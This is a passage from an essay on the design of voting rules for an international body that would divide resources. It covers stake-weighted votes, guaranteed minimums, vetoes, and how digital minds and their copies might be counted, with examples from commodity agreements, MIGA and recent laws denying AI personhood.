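Brighouse and Fleurbaey also argue from autonomy. People should decide for themselves what concerns only them, so in shared matters those who are more affected should have more say. The fourth step is the easiest to question, because a legal right or compensation might protect the few just as well as extra votes would. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that such rights express the same principle, since they leave people in control of matters that affect only them.

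In one theorem, each person's voting weight depends on how much they stand to gain or lose. Let *I* measure how well a person's interests fare under an option, and let *f* be a function that rises more slowly as *I* grows, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. For each pair of options, a person's voting weight is the size of the difference in their *f*(*I*) between the two. If people vote for their own interests, the weighted votes for an option equal the total gains in *f*(*I*) from choosing it, and the votes against equal the total losses. The option with the higher total of *f*(*I*) therefore wins. Because an option's total is the same in every comparison, majorities cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

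The theorem settles the quarrel between X, Y and Z. If each state counts as one person and *f* is the square root, then in a vote between 60/60/0 and the equal division, X and Y would each have a weight of √60 − √40 ≈ 1.4. Z would have a weight of √40 ≈ 6.3, enough to outvote them both. The equal division would also beat every other proposal.

A vote adds nothing when it only divides a resource, because everyone prefers a larger share and whoever sets the weights has already chosen the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people still need to vote when their stakes are known, because a stake shows how much a decision matters to someone but not which option they prefer. Weighting votes by stakes is therefore more useful for questions that involve trade-offs, such as whether to accept a data centre that would bring jobs but use a town's water.

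**People who depend on ceded land.** Suppose a proposal would cede a valley where one million people live. Each would lose 100 units of well-being, while 99 million people elsewhere would each gain half a unit. Under equal votes, the proposal passes by 99 to 1. If votes are weighted by stakes, and stakes are simply these gains and losses, it fails by 100 million votes to 49.5 million. But if the others each gained two units, they would win by 198 million to 100 million and the inhabitants would lose their homes. Two-tier voting weakens the inhabitants' protection further, because their extra votes would go to their country's delegate, who might want to sell the valley.

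Angell and Huseby (2020) argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that the amount of money at stake does not determine the strength of an interest. Rich investors might also claim large stakes in the valley, but a small group of poor people who would lose a site essential to their traditional way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire investor.

**Future generations.** If the population stayed at 8.3 billion and people lived for 80 years, about a trillion more people would live during the next 10,000 years. If a permanent grant of land affected each of them as much as it affected each person today, they would have more than 99% of the total stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give trustees the votes of those who cannot vote, and they favour spreading future generations' votes over the whole electorate. But if every present voter receives the same number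 of extra votes, the balance between voters does not change, so future people would gain only if present voters cared about them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think many do, and warn that institutions which assume voters don't care could make that true.

**Super-beneficiaries.** If votes were weighted by stake, ten million digital minds, each with 1,000 times a human's stake, would outvote all of humanity by 10 billion to 8.3 billion. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even a digital mind with ordinary capacities could have an unusually strong claim to resources, because its owner might soon delete it to make room for a newer model when it could have lived for centuries with enough computing power.

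The division would depend on how much priority *f* gave to the badly off. Suppose a super-beneficiary gets 1,000 times as much well-being as a human from each unit of resources, however many units it already has. The table shows which division between one human and one super-beneficiary would win under different versions of *f*.

| Form of *f* | Winning division |
|---|---|
| *I* (no priority to the badly off) | everything to the super-beneficiary |
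| √*I* | 1,000 times as much to the super-beneficiary |
| log *I* | equal amounts |
| −1/*I* | about 32 times as much to the human |

The last three all give some priority to the badly off but disagree completely about who should receive more. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that a theory of justice must determine how stakes are measured. Angell and Huseby object that this imposes one theory on voters who disagree about justice. In a body that allocates resources, delegates would be meeting largely to settle that disagreement.

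Angell and Huseby would instead weight votes by how much a decision affects each person's interests, without using the weights to pursue social justice. This would still favour a being with 1,000 times as much at stake. They add that people's equal moral worth normally forbids sacrificing the vital interests of some for the benefit of others. That rule could protect humans from super-beneficiaries, but it limits what a vote may decide, whatever each voter's weight.

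### Equal status and the problem of measurement

The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny object that unequal votes make people unequal in their relations with one another. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* answers that people can relate as equals even when their votes differ in weight, and that unequal votes are sometimes more just. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule, even with equal votes, conflicts with political equality because it does not account for the power of numbers, and so for the position of minorities that are always outvoted.

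The reply works well if the extra votes go to different people on different questions, so that people in the valley have more say about the valley and people on the coast more say about the coast. It is less convincing for super-beneficiaries, who would have more votes than humans on almost every question. Humans could reasonably see that as permanently ranking below them.

Measurement is at least as serious a problem. To weight votes by stakes, officials would need to know which of each person's interests a decision would affect, how important those interests were and how badly the decision would harm them. Angell and Huseby acknowledge that collecting this information might be very difficult and invade people's privacy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that the principle is a guideline and that rough estimates are often possible. For example, officials can tell that people in a valley have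 more at stake in its flooding than people on another continent.

Rough estimates of voters' stakes may be enough for a town council, but they would be easy to manipulate in a body that divided the world's energy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, voters have no more reason to vote dishonestly than under simple majority rule, but before then, states would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their stakes. Digital minds make the problem harder because engineers might design them to have very strong preferences. Shulman and Bostrom explain that a mind's choices alone show only how strong its preferences are relative to one another, so comparing a digital mind's preferences with a human's requires some further standard.

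Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca avoid much of this by giving everyone the same total voting power to spread over the decisions that affect them. No official has to measure stakes, and a super-beneficiary gets no more voting power than a human. Angell and Huseby object that the proposal equalises a resource for its own sake. A person affected by many decisions would have less say over each, and so less control over their own life. For an allocation body, a fixed total might still be safer than weights that states could inflate, but it would not stop anyone from gaining votes by creating more minds.

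### Guarantees that do not depend on votes

A guaranteed minimum limits what a majority can take. If X, Y and Z must each receive at least 30 of the 120 units, only 30 units are left for the vote to divide. X and Y can still split those between themselves, but the result is 45/45/30 instead of 60/60/0. In general, if *n* people each have a guaranteed minimum *m* and the total is *T*, the majority controls only *T* − *nm*.

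The guaranteed minimum should belong to each person, because a minimum for each state would reward countries for splitting. It should also name the resources it covers, since a farmer who loses land cannot live on computing power. Minimum shares like those Bostrom and Shulman have suggested would need this detail before they could protect anyone. The majority that divides the resources must also be unable to amend the guarantee, or it could abolish the minimum and then take the resources.

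Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of flourishing digital minds that want to uphold such a guarantee, so that it stays in force once digital minds outnumber humans. They compare the guarantee to the support societies already give to minorities with expensive needs, such as elderly and disabled people. But they also ask whether it is wrong to design minds to consent.

A ban on singling out a group would require the body to state its terms as general rules. For example, it could ask every state to give up 1% of its desert, but it could not take only one state's desert. If X, Y and Z were alike in every relevant way, the ban would force an equal division. Real states differ, so a majority could write a rule that sounded general but applied to only one of them. To detect this, a court would have to look at which states the rule actually burdened.

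Review dates protect people from mistakes in grants that would otherwise be permanent. Their effect depends on what happens if the delegates cannot agree. Under a two-thirds threshold, states with just over a third of the votes can end a grant that expires unless the body renews it, or indefinitely preserve one that continues unless the body revokes it. Ending a grant of computing power could kill the digital minds that ran on it, so the terms would have to give them time to move and somewhere to go. A review is useless once nobody can take the resource back, as might be true of a distant star system that machines had already settled. The body could release such resources in stages, so that no single vote decided the whole allocation.

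### When a veto protects no one

A higher threshold reduces the number of states that a majority can leave out, and unanimity reduces it to zero. But a state with a veto can only choose between the offer and whatever happens without an agreement. If that alternative is terrible, the state may have to accept a terrible offer.

In the mathematician John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, when the parties can freely transfer what they are dividing, each receives what it would have had without an agreement, plus an equal share of what the agreement adds. The table applies this rule to X, Y and Z under unanimity.

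| Units without agreement (X, Y, Z) | Units the agreement adds | Result (X, Y, Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 120 | 40, 40, 40 |
| 40, 10, 0 | 70 | 63.3, 33.3, 23.3 |
| 90, 0, 0 | 30 | 100, 10, 10 |

Z has a veto in every row, but its share falls from 40 units to 10 as X's position without an agreement improves. X might be a state that hosts digital minds and can use them to develop unclaimed energy or space resources during the negotiations. Y and Z would do better under a simple majority, which would let them vote themselves 60 units each, if they could make X comply.

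Delay can weaken Z's position. If X takes more resources each year, X's alternative to an agreement improves and Z has less to bargain for. A minority with a veto over new terms might then have to accept a poor offer now or face a worse one later.

The founders could write into the treaty what happens if the states don't agree. The EU does this for its annual budget. If a year begins without an agreed budget, the Union may generally spend up to one-twelfth of the previous year's amount each month. An allocation body could likewise keep its last terms in force, which would favour whoever had benefited from them. It could close unclaimed resources until the states agreed, but this would hurt people who urgently needed more energy. Or it could divide certain resources equally per person until the states agreed on something else, which would strengthen populous states and weaken the likely hosts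 of digital minds.

None of these defaults would work if powerful states could ignore them. But if inspectors could enforce one, the founders could require each person's guaranteed minimum to be available from the first day, even if the delegates had agreed on nothing else. Even the poorest state could then reject a bad offer without its people losing that minimum.

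## Whether and how digital minds enter the count

Both a guaranteed minimum for each person and votes in proportion to population require a count of persons. Censuses count humans well enough for this purpose. Digital minds would be much harder to count fairly, because whoever owned the hardware could change the number of minds within days.

### Copies and shared votes

Shulman and Bostrom argue that once digital minds formed a large majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them political control, including over transfer payments and property law. If one digital mind and all its copies each made a copy every week, they would outnumber humans after 33 weeks, given enough hardware. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any given cause, societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such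 minds.

Limits on the reproduction of digital minds need not discriminate against them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would probably respond by limiting reproduction, perhaps by requiring permits or a bond to cover each child's needs. Similar limits on digital minds would treat them as humans would treat themselves in the same position.

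An allocation body would struggle to enforce such limits. If votes were based on a population count that included digital minds, a host state would gain votes by licensing more of them, and other states would have to trust its figures or inspect its data centres. Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. All parties could check its source code, and it would report any crime it found and then discard its memories of the inspection. But they warn that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

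Alternatively, people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. If a person makes *k* copies and they all share equally, each of the *k* + 1 minds has 1/(*k* + 1) of a vote. The total stays at one, so nobody gains votes by copying.

Splitting one vote among a person's copies becomes less fair as the copies grow apart. After decades in different countries, they might disagree about almost everything and still have only a fraction of a vote each. Splitting the vote can also reward deleting copies. If a deleted copy's fraction returns to the others, they gain from its death. If the fraction lapses, an opponent can reduce the person's vote by destroying copies.

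The rule also doesn't specify how a digital mind gets its first vote. An emulated human may have had a vote before making any copies, but a company that trains a new AI system has no vote to share with it.

New digital minds could instead wait for a vote, as children do. If the wait were 18 years of experience, a mind running 100 times as fast as a human would qualify in about 66 days. Many minds might be replaced before they qualified if the wait were 18 calendar years, since Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to replace obsolete minds very often.

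### Digital residents in a state's population

States cast the votes in an allocation body, but digital minds could still change the result if the body counts them as population. State C in the five-state world has 36 million people. If it adds 108 million digital residents and the body counts them, C's official population quadruples to 144 million, the same as A's.

| Formula | C's weight | C's share of the weight, before and after | C's Banzhaf index, before and after |
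|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, simple majority | unchanged | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% |
| Square-root weights, 62% | doubles | 17.6% → 30% | 13.0% → 28.0% |
| Population weights, simple majority | quadruples | 12% → 35.3% | 16.7% → 33.3% |
| Double majority | quadruples on the test of population only | states: 20% → 20%; people: 12% → 35.3% | 14.3% → 41.2% |

C gains most under the double majority, where it gets a veto. A proposal now needs the support of states with 65% of the 408 million residents, or 265.2 million, and the other four states have only 264 million between them. Under population weights, D's power falls from 16.7% to zero, although its population has not fallen.

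If a state's voting weight is proportional to its population raised to the power *a*, copying digital minds until its counted population is *m* times as large multiplies its weight by *m*ᵃ. Splitting the state into *m* equal parts multiplies the combined weight by *m*¹⁻ᵃ. Lowering *a* therefore reduces the gain from copying but increases the gain from splitting. With square-root weights (*a* = ½), either one multiplies the weight by √*m*.

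The United States would need about 3.9 billion digital residents to exceed 35% of a world population that included them. Under a 65% population test, it could then block any proposal alone, unless the body copied the EU's rule that a blocking group needs at least four members. Shiller's estimate of billions of digital minds worldwide by 2050 is very uncertain, but it makes this number conceivable. With square-root weights, the same 3.9 billion would raise the American share of the votes from 2.2% to 7.4%.

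In each case the host's government would cast the extra votes, and it might give its digital residents no say in how it used them. The US Constitution of 1787 similarly counted three-fifths of enslaved people when dividing seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Enslaved people could not vote, but their numbers gave slaveholding states more seats and more influence over presidential elections. If an allocation body counted digital residents, a host could likewise use the extra votes to oppose giving them any rights.

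### Counting only humans, freezing the figures or capping each state

The simplest remedy is to count only humans. This suits a body that represents humans in dealings with digital minds, because a host that voted on behalf of its digital residents would represent both parties.

Emulated humans are hard to classify. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an emulation can be conscious and that a person can survive by becoming one. If they are right, a dying woman who had her brain emulated would still be alive, but a body that counted only biological humans would treat her as dead. Her country would also lose voting weight under any formula based on population.

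Counting every emulation would bring back the copying problem. The body could instead count each person born as a human once, for as long as at least one version of that person existed. If each of C's 36 million people made three copies, C would still count as 36 million. This rule applies vote sharing to whole states and has the same weakness, because copies that had grown apart would still count as one person. It would also exclude a mind that began as software, even if nobody could tell it from an emulated human.

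Freezing population figures at a date before digital minds became numerous would avoid these questions. Like a fixed base year for GDP, it would also stop hosts from gaining votes by running more minds.

India froze its seat allocation in 1976 for a different reason. It fixed each state's number of parliamentary seats using the 1971 census, so that states that slowed their population growth would not lose seats. In 2001 it extended the freeze until after 2026. By the 2011 census, a member of the lower house from Uttar Pradesh represented about 2.5 million people and one from Kerala about 1.7 million.

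Freezing population figures worldwide would cause larger gaps. In the UN Population Division's 2024 projections, China's population falls to about 630 million by 2100, less than half its present size, while sub-Saharan Africa's grows by almost 80% within thirty years. A freeze in 2026 would therefore leave future Africans with fewer votes than their population would otherwise earn them, in order to guard against digital minds that would mostly run elsewhere.

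A flat cap on each state's share of the vote would limit the gain from copying digital minds, but it would also penalize states for having large human populations. If no state could have more than 10% of a population-weighted vote, India and China would each lose more than seven percentage points even if they hosted no digital minds. The United States could still rise from 4.2% to 10% by adding about 530 million digital residents.

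The founders could instead count digital residents only up to, say, a tenth of a state's biological population. Every rich state would then have a reason to fill its allowance, and poor states might be unable to afford to fill theirs. The limit could also be harsh on emulated humans. If 30 of every 100 citizens had become emulations, the body would count only 7 of those 30, for a total of 77.

### Two blocs with equal votes

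States could give digital minds their own bloc instead of adding them to national populations. A proposal would need separate majorities of the human bloc and the digital bloc, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund required majorities of developed and developing countries. The digital bloc could not outvote the human bloc, however many copies of digital minds it contained. Digital minds would sit in the allocation body as the other party to the agreement, so the body would no longer represent only humans.

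Commodity agreements used this structure for decades. Under the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting and importing countries set export quotas together to support the price. The exporters had 1,000 votes in total and so did the importers. Each member normally had five basic votes. Exporters divided the rest of their votes in proportion to their basic export quotas, and importers divided theirs in proportion to their recent imports. No member could have more than 400 votes.

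The most important decisions needed two-thirds of the votes cast on each side, so either side could block them. The United States had 400 of the importers' votes, enough to defeat a proposal on the first ballot. But if one member alone was still blocking a proposal on its side at a third ballot, the proposal passed anyway, so no single country had a veto.

It controlled exports, with interruptions, until 1989. The members then suspended export quotas because they couldn't agree on new ones, and the price of coffee fell by roughly half within months. Part of the dispute was among the exporters, as Brazil resisted giving up some of its share to countries that grew the milder coffees importers wanted. The International Coffee Organization still exists but no longer limits exports.

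The International Tin Council also gave producers and consumers equal vote totals, but it fared worse. It bought tin to hold up the price while producers outside the agreement increased their sales. In October 1985 it ran out of money and defaulted on its debts to banks and metal traders. Equal votes did not cause this failure, but they could not prevent it, because the outside producers had not joined the agreement. Digital minds that no registered bloc represents could undermine resource terms in the same way.

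The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA), the part of the World Bank Group that insures foreign investors against risks such as war and expropriation, divides its members into two categories, broadly developed and developing countries. The Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank shareholding review* explains that members have votes for their shares and also *parity votes*, which give the two categories equal voting power however much capital each has paid in.

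Every member receives the same number of parity votes. This can balance the categories because developing countries have fewer shares but many more members. If *n*₁ developed countries hold *S*₁ shares and *n*₂ developing countries hold *S*₂, the number of parity votes for each member is

*p* = (*S*₁ − *S*₂) / (*n*₂ − *n*₁).

For example, if 20 developed countries hold 60,000 shares and 120 developing countries hold 40,000, each member needs 200 parity votes to bring both sides to 64,000 votes. MIGA's founding treaty used 177, which would have balanced the sides if every listed country had joined.

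This method would work badly if one side could create members. Suppose the side with 120 members were digital minds and it added 900 more without buying any shares. Each member's parity votes would fall from 200 to 20, and the two sides would still have 60,400 votes each. But a human state with 100 shares would fall from 0.47% of its side's votes to 0.20%. Digital minds that copied themselves would therefore shift votes from small human states to large ones. The coffee agreement avoids this effect by fixing each side's total at 1,000 votes.

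MIGA also counts all its votes together, so under a simple majority a united category needs only one supporter from the other. That would be dangerous for humans if digital minds tended to vote as one, as many might because they could run on the same model. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes a similar point about liability in an abstract reproduced in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026), warning that a single defect in a shared model can cause harm across many AI entities at once. Under separate majorities, a digital bloc would still need more than half of the human votes.

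Two blocs also make agreement harder. If each approves half of all proposals at random, only a quarter pass, and each human state is decisive half as often as it would be in the human bloc alone. The greater danger is that one company might create most of the digital bloc's voters and design them to share its aims, which would give it control of that bloc's veto. Copies could also outvote the other digital minds in their bloc, because separate blocs protect only humans from being outvoted by copies.

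### The argument over whether digital minds should vote

Shulman and Bostrom base the case for equal treatment on two principles. Under *substrate non-discrimination*, two beings with the same functionality and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. Under *ontogeny non-discrimination*, two beings that differ only in how they came into existence also have the same moral status. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether a special privilege for humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, given how often people have used supposed natural differences to justify oppression.

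One defence of such a privilege is that communities may favour their own members. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this would not exclude digital minds that had become part of human society. A person may have closer ties to an AI adviser at work than to a human stranger on another continent.

The principles concern moral status, however, so they do not settle who should vote. Children have the same moral status as adults but cannot vote. Bostrom and Shulman accept that beings with equal status may need different rules. For instance, a society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies so that nobody gains by making them.

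Opponents want to intervene much earlier, before AI systems have any claim to be counted. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) states that AI systems must not receive legal personhood and should not be designed to deserve it. It also opposes AI systems that can replicate themselves. If every developer complied, AI systems would never create a copying problem, though emulated humans still might.

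*The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* objects that existing liability and competition law could address the concerns that likely motivated the declaration's ban on AI personhood. It adds that AI systems might become sentient without anyone intending it. The declaration would then forbid states from granting personhood to minds that deserved it.

*Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel 2026) lists control of politics through votes first among the powers that personhood brings. Hoel and Aguirre add that the swarm-like nature of frontier systems makes them an even worse fit for personhood. This objection is stronger against votes than against protection from cruelty, because giving each mind in a swarm a vote requires knowing how many minds it contains, while forbidding cruelty to the swarm does not.

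*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) offers a position between full personhood and none. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, and one of its examples is "sanctionability without suffrage". A court can seize a ship to pay for the damage it has caused, although ships have no vote. Companies also own property and make contracts without voting.

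This works well for ordinary commerce. It works less well for resource terms, because a body in which digital minds had no say could vote to abolish their property. They would need either a bloc with a veto or a guarantee the human majority could not repeal. The case for this kind of protection is much stronger than the case for adding digital minds to national electorates, where each new copy would dilute everyone else's vote.

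### What the law says in late 2026

No country gives AI systems a vote, and several American states have passed laws against treating them as persons. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts such bills in twelve states since 2022, four of which (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have enacted them. Tennessee's governor signed its law in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

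Idaho law denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" but leaves companies and cities as legal persons (*Idaho Legislation*). Liebman (2026) notes in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the laws in Idaho and Utah stop courts, agencies and lawmakers from recognising such personhood. The Idaho law does not mention emulated humans, so a court would have to decide whether an emulation was artificial intelligence, an inanimate object or a person who had moved to new hardware.

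More states may deny AI personhood. Oklahoma's House passed a bill to do so 94 to 2 in March 2026. Representative Cody Maynard, who supported it, told the Oklahoma Voice that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) describes a similar proposal from September. Ohio has a bill too, but *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules in 2026.

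The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises these laws and bills because none has an expiry date or requires lawmakers to revisit it as the science changes. It reports that a challenge to Utah's law was still pending in June. Supporters mostly want to stop companies from blaming their software for harm. That aim is reasonable, but a law could achieve it without deciding the status of every future digital mind.

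These laws would not bind an allocation body. Its founding treaty would define the body's electorate and population, and could exclude digital minds that a member state treated as persons or include minds that a member state did not.

### What each bloc would count

Even with separate blocs, the human bloc would need an internal formula. It could use equal votes, population, square roots or a double majority, each with the same strengths and faults it has without digital minds. Choosing a formula could be as contentious as dividing votes between the blocs, judging by the coffee agreement, under which exporters quarrelled with one another over shares as well as with importers.

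The digital bloc would first need a unit to count. Suppose it has two groups, each using 1,000 units of computing power. Group P is one mind and its 999 copies, each running on one unit. Group Q is ten unrelated minds, each running on 100 units and thinking 100 times as fast as a mind in Group P.

| Unit counted | P's share of the votes | Q's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 99% | 1% |
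| Lineages (a mind and all its copies) | 9% | 91% |
| Computing power | 50% | 50% |
| Distinct interests | depends on how far the copies disagree | depends on how far the ten minds disagree |

Counting each copy separately rewards whoever makes the most copies, and it requires a rule for copies that are not running. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) argues that the law could recognise some AI systems as persons and still require an off-switch, if switching a system off only suspended it and preserved its state. Letting suspended minds keep their votes would allow an owner to store billions of voters cheaply, while removing their votes would allow whoever controlled the switch to suspend opponents before a ballot.

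Lineages are harder to multiply, because training a new mind costs more than copying an old one. But developers could make small changes to a model and present the result as a new lineage, so someone would have to decide how much change makes a lineage new. If most digital minds descended from a few companies' models, the bloc might have only a handful of voters.

Inspectors could measure computing power more easily than they could trace ancestry. But weighting votes by computing power would be as circular as weighting them by GDP, because computing power is one of the resources the body would divide. This weighting would also favour rich minds over poor ones.

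Counting interests comes closest to the purpose of representation, because a thousand copies need more than one advocate only if they have come to want different things. But officials would have to judge when two minds' interests had become distinct, and copies could pretend to disagree to gain votes. Every group would have a reason to exaggerate its internal differences, as it would its stakes if votes were weighted by them.
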